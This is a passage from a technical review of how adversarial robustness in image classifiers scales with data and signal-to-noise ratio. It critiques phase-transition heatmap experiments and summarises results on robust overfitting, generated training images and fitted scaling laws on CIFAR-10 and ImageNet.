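| CIFAR-10 | 1,000–10,000 | 0.4–10 | 160–1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100–1,000 | 0.4–10 | 16–100,000 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Clean and robust accuracy rose with both n and SNR on all three datasets, and Zhang and colleagues report a clear phase transition in each. But n·SNR² is never below 16 in these grids, so none of the boundaries can lie at n·SNR² = 1. Only the slopes of the boundaries could test the theory, and the paper doesn't report them.

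Zhang and colleagues apply the same cut-off to clean and robust accuracy within a dataset, but do not explain why they chose 0.93, 0.65 and 0.70. The meaning of a cut-off depends on the number of classes, since guessing gives 50% accuracy with two classes and 10% with ten. On Tiny-ImageNet, they probably used a subset of the 200 classes, because a training set of 100 images would leave at least half of the full set without an example.

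The attack budgets also differ between datasets. The paper calls the CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet attacks weaker than the MNIST attack, but the budget it states for Tiny-ImageNet is twice the MNIST budget. These runs use only one budget per dataset, so the maps do not show how the boundary moves as the attack gets stronger.

The researchers also do not describe the test set separately, so it is unclear whether the test images are noisy. They add the noise "to produce the sample used for our experiments", which suggests that training and test images both receive it. Noise in the test images would make each one harder to recognise at low SNR, even for a model with unlimited training data. If the test images are clean, the model is trained on one distribution and tested on another. Either problem could reduce accuracy at low SNR, even if the model has not memorised any noise.

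Real images vary in other ways, which complicates the predicted slope. Two photographs of cats differ in pose and background even before anyone adds noise. Suppose this variation acts like extra noise that would give an SNR of S₀ on its own. The effective SNR then satisfies

1/SNR_eff² = 1/SNR² + 1/S₀²

If S₀ is 2, lowering the nominal SNR from 10 to 2 only about doubles the number of examples needed, whereas the rule with nominal SNR predicts a 25-fold increase. At high SNR, removing more of the added noise no longer helps, so the contour should approach a vertical line. A slope of −1/2 is a reasonable prediction only where the added noise dominates.

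### Several norms at once and a larger transformer

Another set of grids uses ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, with the same ranges of n and SNR for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the three budgets are 1, 0.05 and 0.0017 times ‖μ‖, and on CIFAR-10 they are one fifth as large. Robust accuracy was lower than under a single-norm attack, but the two regions remained.

On MNIST, the ℓ∞ attack cannot have contributed to this fall. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.0017‖μ‖ gives an ℓ2 length of about 0.047‖μ‖, which is within the ℓ2 budget. The added difficulty must come from the ℓ1 attack, so the experiment tests fewer kinds of attack than its description suggests.

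Zhang and colleagues also tried ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million images. They froze everything except the attention matrices in the last layer, which they trained against five-step PGD with a budget of ‖μ‖/20. Accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet again rose with n and SNR.

This result shows that the pattern also occurs in networks that are not very small. But the result is a weaker test of the scaling rule, because n counts only the images in the final round of training, not those used to train the frozen layers. The frozen layers also transform the noise before it reaches the trainable part, so the features may have a very different SNR from the pixels. The measured robust accuracy may also be too high, because the attack used only five steps.

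### Heatmaps from ordinary training

The synthetic grid closely follows an earlier one that Jiang and colleagues used for ordinary training, with the same dimension, number of patches, learning rate and target loss. Their grid ran from 2 to 20 in n and from 0.16 to 15.6 in SNR. They plotted test loss on 100 clean inputs, split the map into two colours at a loss of 0.2, and drew the curve n·SNR² = 1,000 over it. The curve almost follows the edge between the colours.

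Comparing the heatmap with a curve is a better test than showing the heatmap alone, because the curve commits the researchers to a specific exponent. Jiang and colleagues call the curve theoretically derived, but their theorem supplies only the exponent, so the constant of 1,000 has to come from the data. Inside the grid, the curve runs from an SNR of 7.1 at n = 20 to 15.6 at n = 4, a little over a factor of two. Over this range, a curve with a slightly different exponent and its own constant might fit about as well.

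Test loss also differs from accuracy. A loss of 0.2 corresponds to a typical probability of 82% for the correct class, so a model can exceed the cut-off while classifying every input correctly.

For MNIST, Jiang and colleagues added noise only to a border four pixels wide, which is mostly blank in the original images. They set the SNR by multiplying the digit and the noise by different factors, such as 1/6 and 5/6 for an SNR of 0.2. Signal and noise occupy separate regions, as in the patch model. This avoids some of the problems of covering the whole image with noise, such as hiding the digit. Test loss fell as n increased from 3,000 to 8,400 and as SNR increased from 0.2 to 2. Experiments on adversarial training could use the same design.

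Kou and colleagues instead varied the dimension from 100 to 1,100 and the signal length from 1 to 11, keeping n at 20 and σ at 1. They trained a convolutional network with 10 filters per class for 100 steps at each setting, and every run ended with a training loss below 0.01. They used 1,000 test inputs per setting, which gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points at their cut-off of 20% error. That cut-off equals the lower bound on error that their theorem gives for the failure side of the boundary when 10% of labels are wrong.

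Varying d helps distinguish two predictions that are easy to confuse when only n and SNR change. As d rises from 100 to 1,100, the signal length at the boundary should grow 1.8-fold if n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) is constant, but 3.3-fold if n·SNR² is. The heatmap has the data needed for this comparison, although Kou and colleagues do not report a fitted exponent. The phase diagram of Cao and colleagues illustrates their theorem and contains no measurements.

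### Putting every cell on one axis

Plotting the robust accuracy of every cell against n·SNR² is a more demanding test of the scaling rule and needs no cut-off. If accuracy depends only on this product, all the points fall on one curve, and cells such as n = 4 with SNR 2 and n = 16 with SNR 1 have the same accuracy. Repeating the plot with n·SNR^a for different values of a, and choosing the value that leaves the least scatter, gives an estimate of the exponent. Retraining with new random data shows how uncertain that estimate is.

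Some scatter would remain even if the theory were right, because robust error under an ℓ2 attack in the Gaussian mixture depends on both ‖μ‖/σ and n·SNR², and raising the SNR at fixed d raises both. A cleaner design fixes ‖μ‖/σ and varies the SNR by changing d. Models with the same n/d should then have nearly the same robust error.

In the simulations that accompany their exact formulas for linear classifiers, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi compare measured accuracy with a complete predicted curve. The curve has no adjustable constant, so an error in its height or shape would show up as clearly as one in its slope. The researchers calculate each classifier's robust error from an exact formula, which avoids the measurement error that comes from using a test set or searching for the worst perturbation. With 100 training runs per point, little noise remains from the choice of training set.

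Taheri and colleagues measure error on 3,000 test inputs in each of 20 runs, so at 50% error the sampling error from the test inputs alone is about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 5 points in the synthetic heatmaps. Both sets of simulations match the predicted curves. However, each uses only one value of the dimension d and a signal whose length is about equal to the noise level per coordinate, so they test how error depends on n/d but not the trade-off between n and SNR. For transformers, there is no exact curve to compare with.

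### Whether the transition narrows

Sharpness needs a separate test, because a gradual change can follow the scaling rule perfectly. A strict transition should narrow as d grows, as it did for the averaging classifier under an ℓ∞ attack. The figures below are calculated for the same classifier under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5‖μ‖, on a Gaussian mixture with SNR 0.1, where ‖μ‖ grows as √d to keep the SNR fixed:

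| d | n at 90% robust error | n at 50% | n at 10% | Ratio of last to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 33 | 454 | about 500 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 33 | 65 | 4.1 |
| 100,000 | 27 | 33 | 41 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 31 | 33 | 36 | 1.15 |

As d grows, the transition narrows but its midpoint stays in place. At d = 1,000, close to the dimension of the synthetic heatmaps, the transition in this example is so gradual that "threshold" describes it poorly. A stronger signal sharpens the transition, but a map at a single dimension cannot show whether it would narrow further at higher dimensions.

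For a transformer, the corresponding experiment would repeat the grid at, say, d = 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384, with the SNR values and ε/‖μ‖ unchanged, and measure the boundary's width as the ratio between the values of n at 10% and 90% robust error. Zhang and colleagues run their synthetic grid at a single value of d. Kou and colleagues vary d but keep n fixed and do not measure the width.

### Attacks, seeds and a control

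A weak attack distorts the contour if it misses damaging perturbations more often in some cells than in others. This is a particular concern for transformers because once attention has settled almost entirely on one patch, small changes to the input barely affect the attention weights, so the gradient contains little information about how to redirect them. PGD and APGD follow the gradient and could miss a perturbation that redirects attention. Several random starts and the full AutoAttack package would provide a stronger check.

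Synthetic data allow a further check that uses no gradients. Because the experimenter knows both classes' signals, an attack can shift every patch by a distance ε in the direction from the true class's signal to the other class's signal. If this fixed perturbation fools a model more often than PGD does, PGD overestimates the model's robustness.

Running several random seeds per cell, each with a new training set and new starting weights, would show how much of the contour's shape is due to chance. With 20 seeds, one could plot the median and spread of accuracy in each cell. A wide spread near the boundary would be informative, because a cell with 75% average accuracy might contain models that all reach 75%, or equal numbers at 50% and 100%.

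The target loss L₀ may also affect where the boundary lies. Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires n·SNR² = Ω(1) for small attacks, but the stricter n·SNR² = Ω(1/L₀) for larger ones. Both conditions give a slope of −1/2 when L₀ is the same in every cell, so the existing maps cannot distinguish them, but runs with different values of L₀ could. If the stricter condition describes the true boundary, lowering L₀ from 0.01 to 0.001 should raise the required n tenfold.

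The most important missing comparison is a clean-training control, in which an ordinary network is trained on the same data to the same loss and then tested under the same attack. Without this control, a boundary in robust accuracy could simply be the boundary for learning the task at all. The clean-accuracy heatmaps of Zhang and colleagues are not such a control because their networks are adversarially trained. The earlier grid of Jiang and colleagues is not one either, because it has one noise patch 20 times stronger than the others, a wider attention layer and no attack at test time.

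Running both kinds of training at several budgets would show whether the attack determines where the robust contour lies. If the robust contour stays next to the clean one as ε grows, the attack has little effect on its position. If the attack matters as it does for the averaging classifier, the n needed for 50% robust accuracy should rise in proportion to ε²/(‖μ‖² − ε²), which is about 130 times larger at ε = 0.5‖μ‖ than at ε = 0.05‖μ‖. Zhang and colleagues compare three budgets in a separate set of runs, but only for one combination of n and SNR.

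## How robust accuracy grows with data on real image sets

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 47% in 2018, with the 50,000 original training images, to 73.71% in 2024, with 500 million training samples, most of them artificial images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported the higher figure in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), measured against AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists their model first on RobustBench, and none of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from RobustBench were published after 2024. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Huang, Chen and Lin report 56.42% with a budget of 4/255 in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026).

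Networks also grew and training methods improved over these years, so the headline figures do not isolate the effect of more data. A few experiments isolate it better by varying mainly the number of images. They add no noise to the photographs, unlike the grids in the previous section, and no sudden jump in robust accuracy was reported in any of them.

### Subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of three image sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 photographed house numbers. Each subset was balanced across classes, and each larger subset contained the smaller ones, so differences in accuracy between subset sizes come from the added images, not resampling. For every subset size and test budget, they plotted the best accuracy over all training budgets and model sizes, to measure how hard the data are rather than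 how good one model is.

On all three sets, it took many more training images to reach a given accuracy with an attack than without one. Only SVHN is large enough to show the curves flattening, and there clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

Schmidt and colleagues plotted these curves without fitting a formula. Each point is the best result at that sample size, which could hide a jump in a single model's curve. The main plots also cannot show the harm that adversarial training sometimes does at very small n, because the best result can come from ordinary training.

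On the full CIFAR-10 set, robust accuracy was near-perfect on training images but only 47% on test images, the clearest sign of a shortage of data. The same network classified about 87% of clean test images correctly. (The paper prints this figure as an error rate, evidently by mistake.) On MNIST, robust test accuracy was around 90%, close to robust training accuracy.

To test thresholding on MNIST, the researchers replaced the network's first layer with two fixed filters, which turn a pixel of brightness x into max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)). If ε is at most 1/2, both filters still output zero for a black pixel that the attacker brightens by up to ε. At ε = 0.1, the first filter still outputs at least 0.8 for a white pixel after an attack.

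Besides reducing the data needed, the filters gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness at ε = 0.1 even without adversarial training. The original network could have learned such filters, so part of its extra data went to learning what a designer can build in.

### Robust overfitting

Any curve of robust accuracy against n also depends on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test error falls at first and then rises, while robust training error keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, test error usually keeps falling or levels off as training continues.

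| Data | ℓ∞ budget | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Under ℓ2 attacks, the rise was smaller on the first three sets, between 1.2 and 5.7 percentage points, but reached 31.8 points on ImageNet. A large training set alone therefore does not prevent a large rise. ImageNet has far more images than CIFAR-10, but it divides them among a hundred times as many classes.

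On CIFAR-10, the lowest error came shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Gentler schedules made the error curve smoother, but neither they nor changes to the network's size removed the later rise in error. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which uses the version of the network saved at the epoch with the lowest error on held-out images.

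Early stopping reduced robust error about as much as the algorithmic progress of the preceding years had. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached a robust error of 43.2%, compared with 43.4% for TRADES, a training loss that balances clean and robust error and was then a leading method. Rice and colleagues chose the best epoch using the test set, which makes such figures slightly optimistic. Their finding fits Li and Li's account, described earlier, in which a network first learns the signal and later memorises the noise of individual examples.

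### How the overfitting disappears

The most detailed measurement of how robust overfitting depends on data comes from Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They added artificial CIFAR-10 images from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into pictures step by step. The classifier was a WideResNet-28-10, a common convolutional network whose two numbers give its depth and its width. Training always lasted 400 epochs, and about 70% of the images in each batch were artificial whenever the researchers used any. Only the number of different artificial images varied. The accuracies below are under AutoAttack at 8/255:

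| Generated images | Best epoch | Last epoch | Loss from overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% | 9.1 points |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% | 5.4 |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% | 0.8 |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% | 0 |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% | 0 |
| 10 million | 64.2% | 64.3% | 0 |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% | 0 |

The last column comes closest to showing a threshold, because most of the overfitting disappears between 100,000 and 200,000 generated images. Robust accuracy changes more gradually. Doubling the number of generated images adds at most 5.7 points at the last epoch and about three at the best epoch.

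The stopping rule also changes how many images are needed to reach a given accuracy. Reaching 55% robust accuracy takes between 100,000 and 200,000 generated images at the last epoch, but fewer than 50,000 at the best epoch. Most rows come from a single run, but five repeated runs with a million images had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger differences between rows.

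Above 500,000 images, robust accuracy in the table barely changes, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity. More data help partly by making longer training worthwhile. Each epoch uses about 35,000 generated images, so 400 epochs use at most 14 million, however many are available. When Wang and colleagues trained on 20 million images with larger batches, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%.

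As the number of generated images grew, accuracy on the training images fell while test accuracy rose. In the linear classifiers of Taheri and colleagues, test error similarly dropped just after the model could no longer fit its training set. The resemblance may be superficial, since no equivalent of the exact threshold δ* is known for deep networks.

### From unlabelled photographs to generated ones

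The first large gains came from real photographs without labels. Carmon and colleagues applied the self-training procedure from their theorem to CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. Their network has a robust accuracy of 59.53%, according to the RobustBench table reproduced on *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website. In later experiments by Wang and colleagues, the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 54.4%, about five points lower, although the training recipes differ.

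Researchers then turned to generated images. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, compared three kinds of generator. Images from an early diffusion model raised robust accuracy by 6.29 points over the original training set, while images from the other two raised it by 1.55 and 1.07 points. Training on a million generated images alone worked better than training on just the 50,000 originals. Half a million real photographs from Tiny Images still worked better than the generated ones.

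*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) closed the gap between training with generated images and training with additional real ones, using 100 million generated images. Its best network reached 66.10% robust accuracy, slightly above the 65.87% of the best model trained with additional real data. Wang and colleagues later used a better diffusion model to match Gowal and colleagues' result for the smaller WideResNet with a hundredth as many generated images.

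The next table puts these results together, all for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and AutoAttack:

| Work | Added images | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 real, unlabelled | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million generated | WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% |
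| Wang and colleagues | 1 million generated | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.35% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 million generated | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% |
| Huang and colleagues | 50 million generated | Vision transformer | 72.03% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 500 million samples, 300 million different generated images | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% |

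Other image sets show the same diminishing returns. On CIFAR-100, the first million generated images raised robust accuracy from 30.0% to 38.7%, and the next 49 million raised it to 42.7%. On SVHN, the same additions raised it from 56.8% to 61.9% and then to 64.0%. The results without generated images come from other groups' training recipes, so the first gain on each set probably overstates the effect of data.

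Huang and colleagues' result also depends on a change in method. They trained the classifier so that its internal features on attacked images resembled those of a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, this added 2.4 points without generated images, but only about 0.7 points with a million. It also added about 0.7 points to a transformer trained with 50 million generated images.

The ImageNet experiments started from a network pretrained on other images and used a perturbation budget of 4/255. Adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 49.40%. Four million generated images raised this to 54.34%, and matching the diffusion model's features raised it to 56.42%. Because of the pretraining, the ImageNet training set is only part of the data behind these figures.

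### What a generated image adds

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues for the Gaussian mixture covers every algorithm, including one that fits a generator to n examples and then trains a classifier on the generator's output. Generated images therefore do not count towards n, however many there are.

The generator of Wang and colleagues learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, yet the resulting classifier reached 70.69% robust accuracy. Those images therefore contained enough information for at least that level of robustness, given the assumptions about pictures that designers build into generators and classifiers. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. The number of images was an obstacle for the training methods of the time, but it did not limit robust accuracy to 47%.

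Results on Tiny-ImageNet suggest that generated images help more when the generator has trained on additional data. A million images from a generator trained on Tiny-ImageNet alone raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. With a generator trained on the much larger ImageNet, which contains the same classes, accuracy reached 31.3%. The second classifier also trained on a larger share of generated images (80% instead of 60%), which may explain part of the difference.

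Robust accuracy depends on the quality of the generated images as well as their number. The usual measure of quality is FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two match more closely. With a million generated CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy was 57.8% at an FID of 35.5 and 63.4% at an FID of 1.8. It is less clear why generated images help. Wang and colleagues think it is because some are hard to classify robustly, whereas Huang and colleagues cite evidence that they are easier to classify than real ones and doubt that quality is the main factor.

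### The fitted scaling law

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to robust performance as a function of model size and data. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, and repeated this with generators of different quality. The networks saw each image only once, apart from rare repeats. For N parameters and D images of perfect quality, the fitted test loss is

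L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

This is the TRADES loss, which mixes performance on clean and attacked images. Each of the first two terms is a power law, so it shrinks by a fixed factor whenever N or D grows by a fixed factor. Using ten times as many images reduces the second term to 59% of its value. The constant 0.48 would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. For imperfect images, the formula has a higher constant and a different coefficient on D.

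A straight line converts loss into robust accuracy:

robust accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75·L

This accuracy is for a 40-step PGD attack, which typically gives values about one point higher than AutoAttack. The table below, calculated from the published parameters, applies the formula to a network as large as the record holder (366 million parameters) and images from the best of the generators:

| Training images | Predicted robust accuracy | Gain from ten times the data |
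|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 63% | – |
| 50 million | 70% | 6.7 points |
| 500 million | 74% | 3.9 |
| 5 billion | 76% | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 79% | – |

The prediction for 500 million images is close to the record model's 73.71%, even though the fit used only runs with 100 million images or fewer.

The formula, a sum of power laws, closely followed the measured losses and predicted the results for two generators left out of the fitting. This makes a large jump between 5 and 100 million images unlikely. The formula's smoothness is not itself evidence against a threshold, because any sum of power laws is smooth by construction. The researchers also excluded small networks trained on large, high-quality sets, because these underfitted the data.

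The smallest training set in the fit is a hundred times the size of CIFAR-10, so the fit does not cover a threshold at a smaller n. The main evidence at those sizes comes from the subsets of Schmidt and colleagues and the table of Wang and colleagues. Because each image appears about once in training, a larger D also means more training steps, and the exponent 0.23 describes the combined effect of more data and more steps.

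### Where the curve levels off

With an unlimited network and unlimited perfect images, the formula gives a robust accuracy of 90%. With the best generator in the study, the limit is about 84%. Both figures are long extrapolations. A second formula accounts for networks overfitting to flawed images. Its constant is 0.52, which lowers the 90% to 87%.

A third approach fits a power law in computing power with no constant term, so its predicted loss never levels off. For a budget of 10²⁵ operations, several thousand times that of the record model, the three approaches predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63. The same straight line converts these losses to robust accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The existing runs do not determine the shape of the curve at that budget.

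Part of the ceiling may come from the attack itself. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the record model. If people could classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The researchers judged that 727 of the 2,629 images were no longer recognisable as their labelled class, and some of these clearly resembled another class. Excluding the 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

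The earlier calculation by Bhagoji and colleagues found no overlap between two CIFAR-10 classes until the budget was more than six times larger. The two findings are compatible because that calculation compares only images already in the dataset. An attacked horse can look like a dog without being close to any dog in CIFAR-10. If some attacked images do look like another class, robust error on natural images cannot reach zero at the standard budget, however much data is used. But the human study used only three people, all from the research team, and only images altered to fool one network.

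### Scaling without adversarial training

A 2025 study of scaling compares existing image models, most of them without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the average share of successful attacks falls with the number of parameters x as

attack success (%) = 141.18 − 13.39·log₁₀ x

Ten times as many parameters lower attack success by about 13.4 points. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a conference abstract, reports that ten times as much training data lowers it by only about 3.2 points. The trend line for parameters reaches zero attack success at about 35 billion, so it can describe only a limited range of model sizes.

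These attacks are random perturbations, geometric masks, pasted objects, image corruptions and changes of style. They do not search for the worst change within a budget, so the percentages cannot be compared with AutoAttack results. The models also differ in architecture, training objective and choice of data. Some models trained on carefully selected images, such as DINOv2, did better than others trained on much larger sets, so the slope for data partly reflects which images were used, not just how many. The fitted trend is again smooth.

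### A hypothesis about easy and hard features

In the Gaussian mixture, all inputs are classified using the same signal vector, so when the signal is strong relative to the noise, nearly all of them become robust at about the same sample size n. Photographs contain many cues, some much easier to learn than others, so robust accuracy could rise smoothly with n instead of jumping at a sharp threshold.

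Suppose the test images fall into groups that each depend on a different feature, and a network learns a feature robustly once the number of training images n exceeds c/s², where s is the feature's signal-to-noise ratio and c is a constant. Each group then switches abruptly from failure to success at a different n. If there are ten groups of equal size and each threshold is twice the previous one, each doubling of the data adds ten percentage points to robust accuracy, so the overall curve looks gradual.

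A suitable spread of thresholds would produce a power law. To match the exponent of 0.23, the share of images whose group still fails at sample size n, excluding images that no amount of data can fix, would have to shrink as n^(−0.23). The threshold sample size is proportional to 1/s², where s is the signal-to-noise ratio, so the share of images with a ratio below s would have to grow as s^0.46.

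None of the image studies above tests this hypothesis. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence for its premise that features differ in robustness. They started with only the strongest directions of variation in a CIFAR-10 network's internal features and added weaker ones step by step. Robust accuracy rose and then fell, so the attack appears to exploit the weaker directions more. But they did not vary n or test whether a network learns each feature abruptly.

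A rival explanation is that every image becomes robust gradually, as in the Gaussian mixture when ‖μ‖/σ is small. To tell the two apart, one could train several networks at each of many sample sizes and record, for every test image, the share of networks that resist the attack. If the hypothesis is right, this share should rise from near zero to near one over a narrow range of n for most images, and those ranges should differ widely between images.
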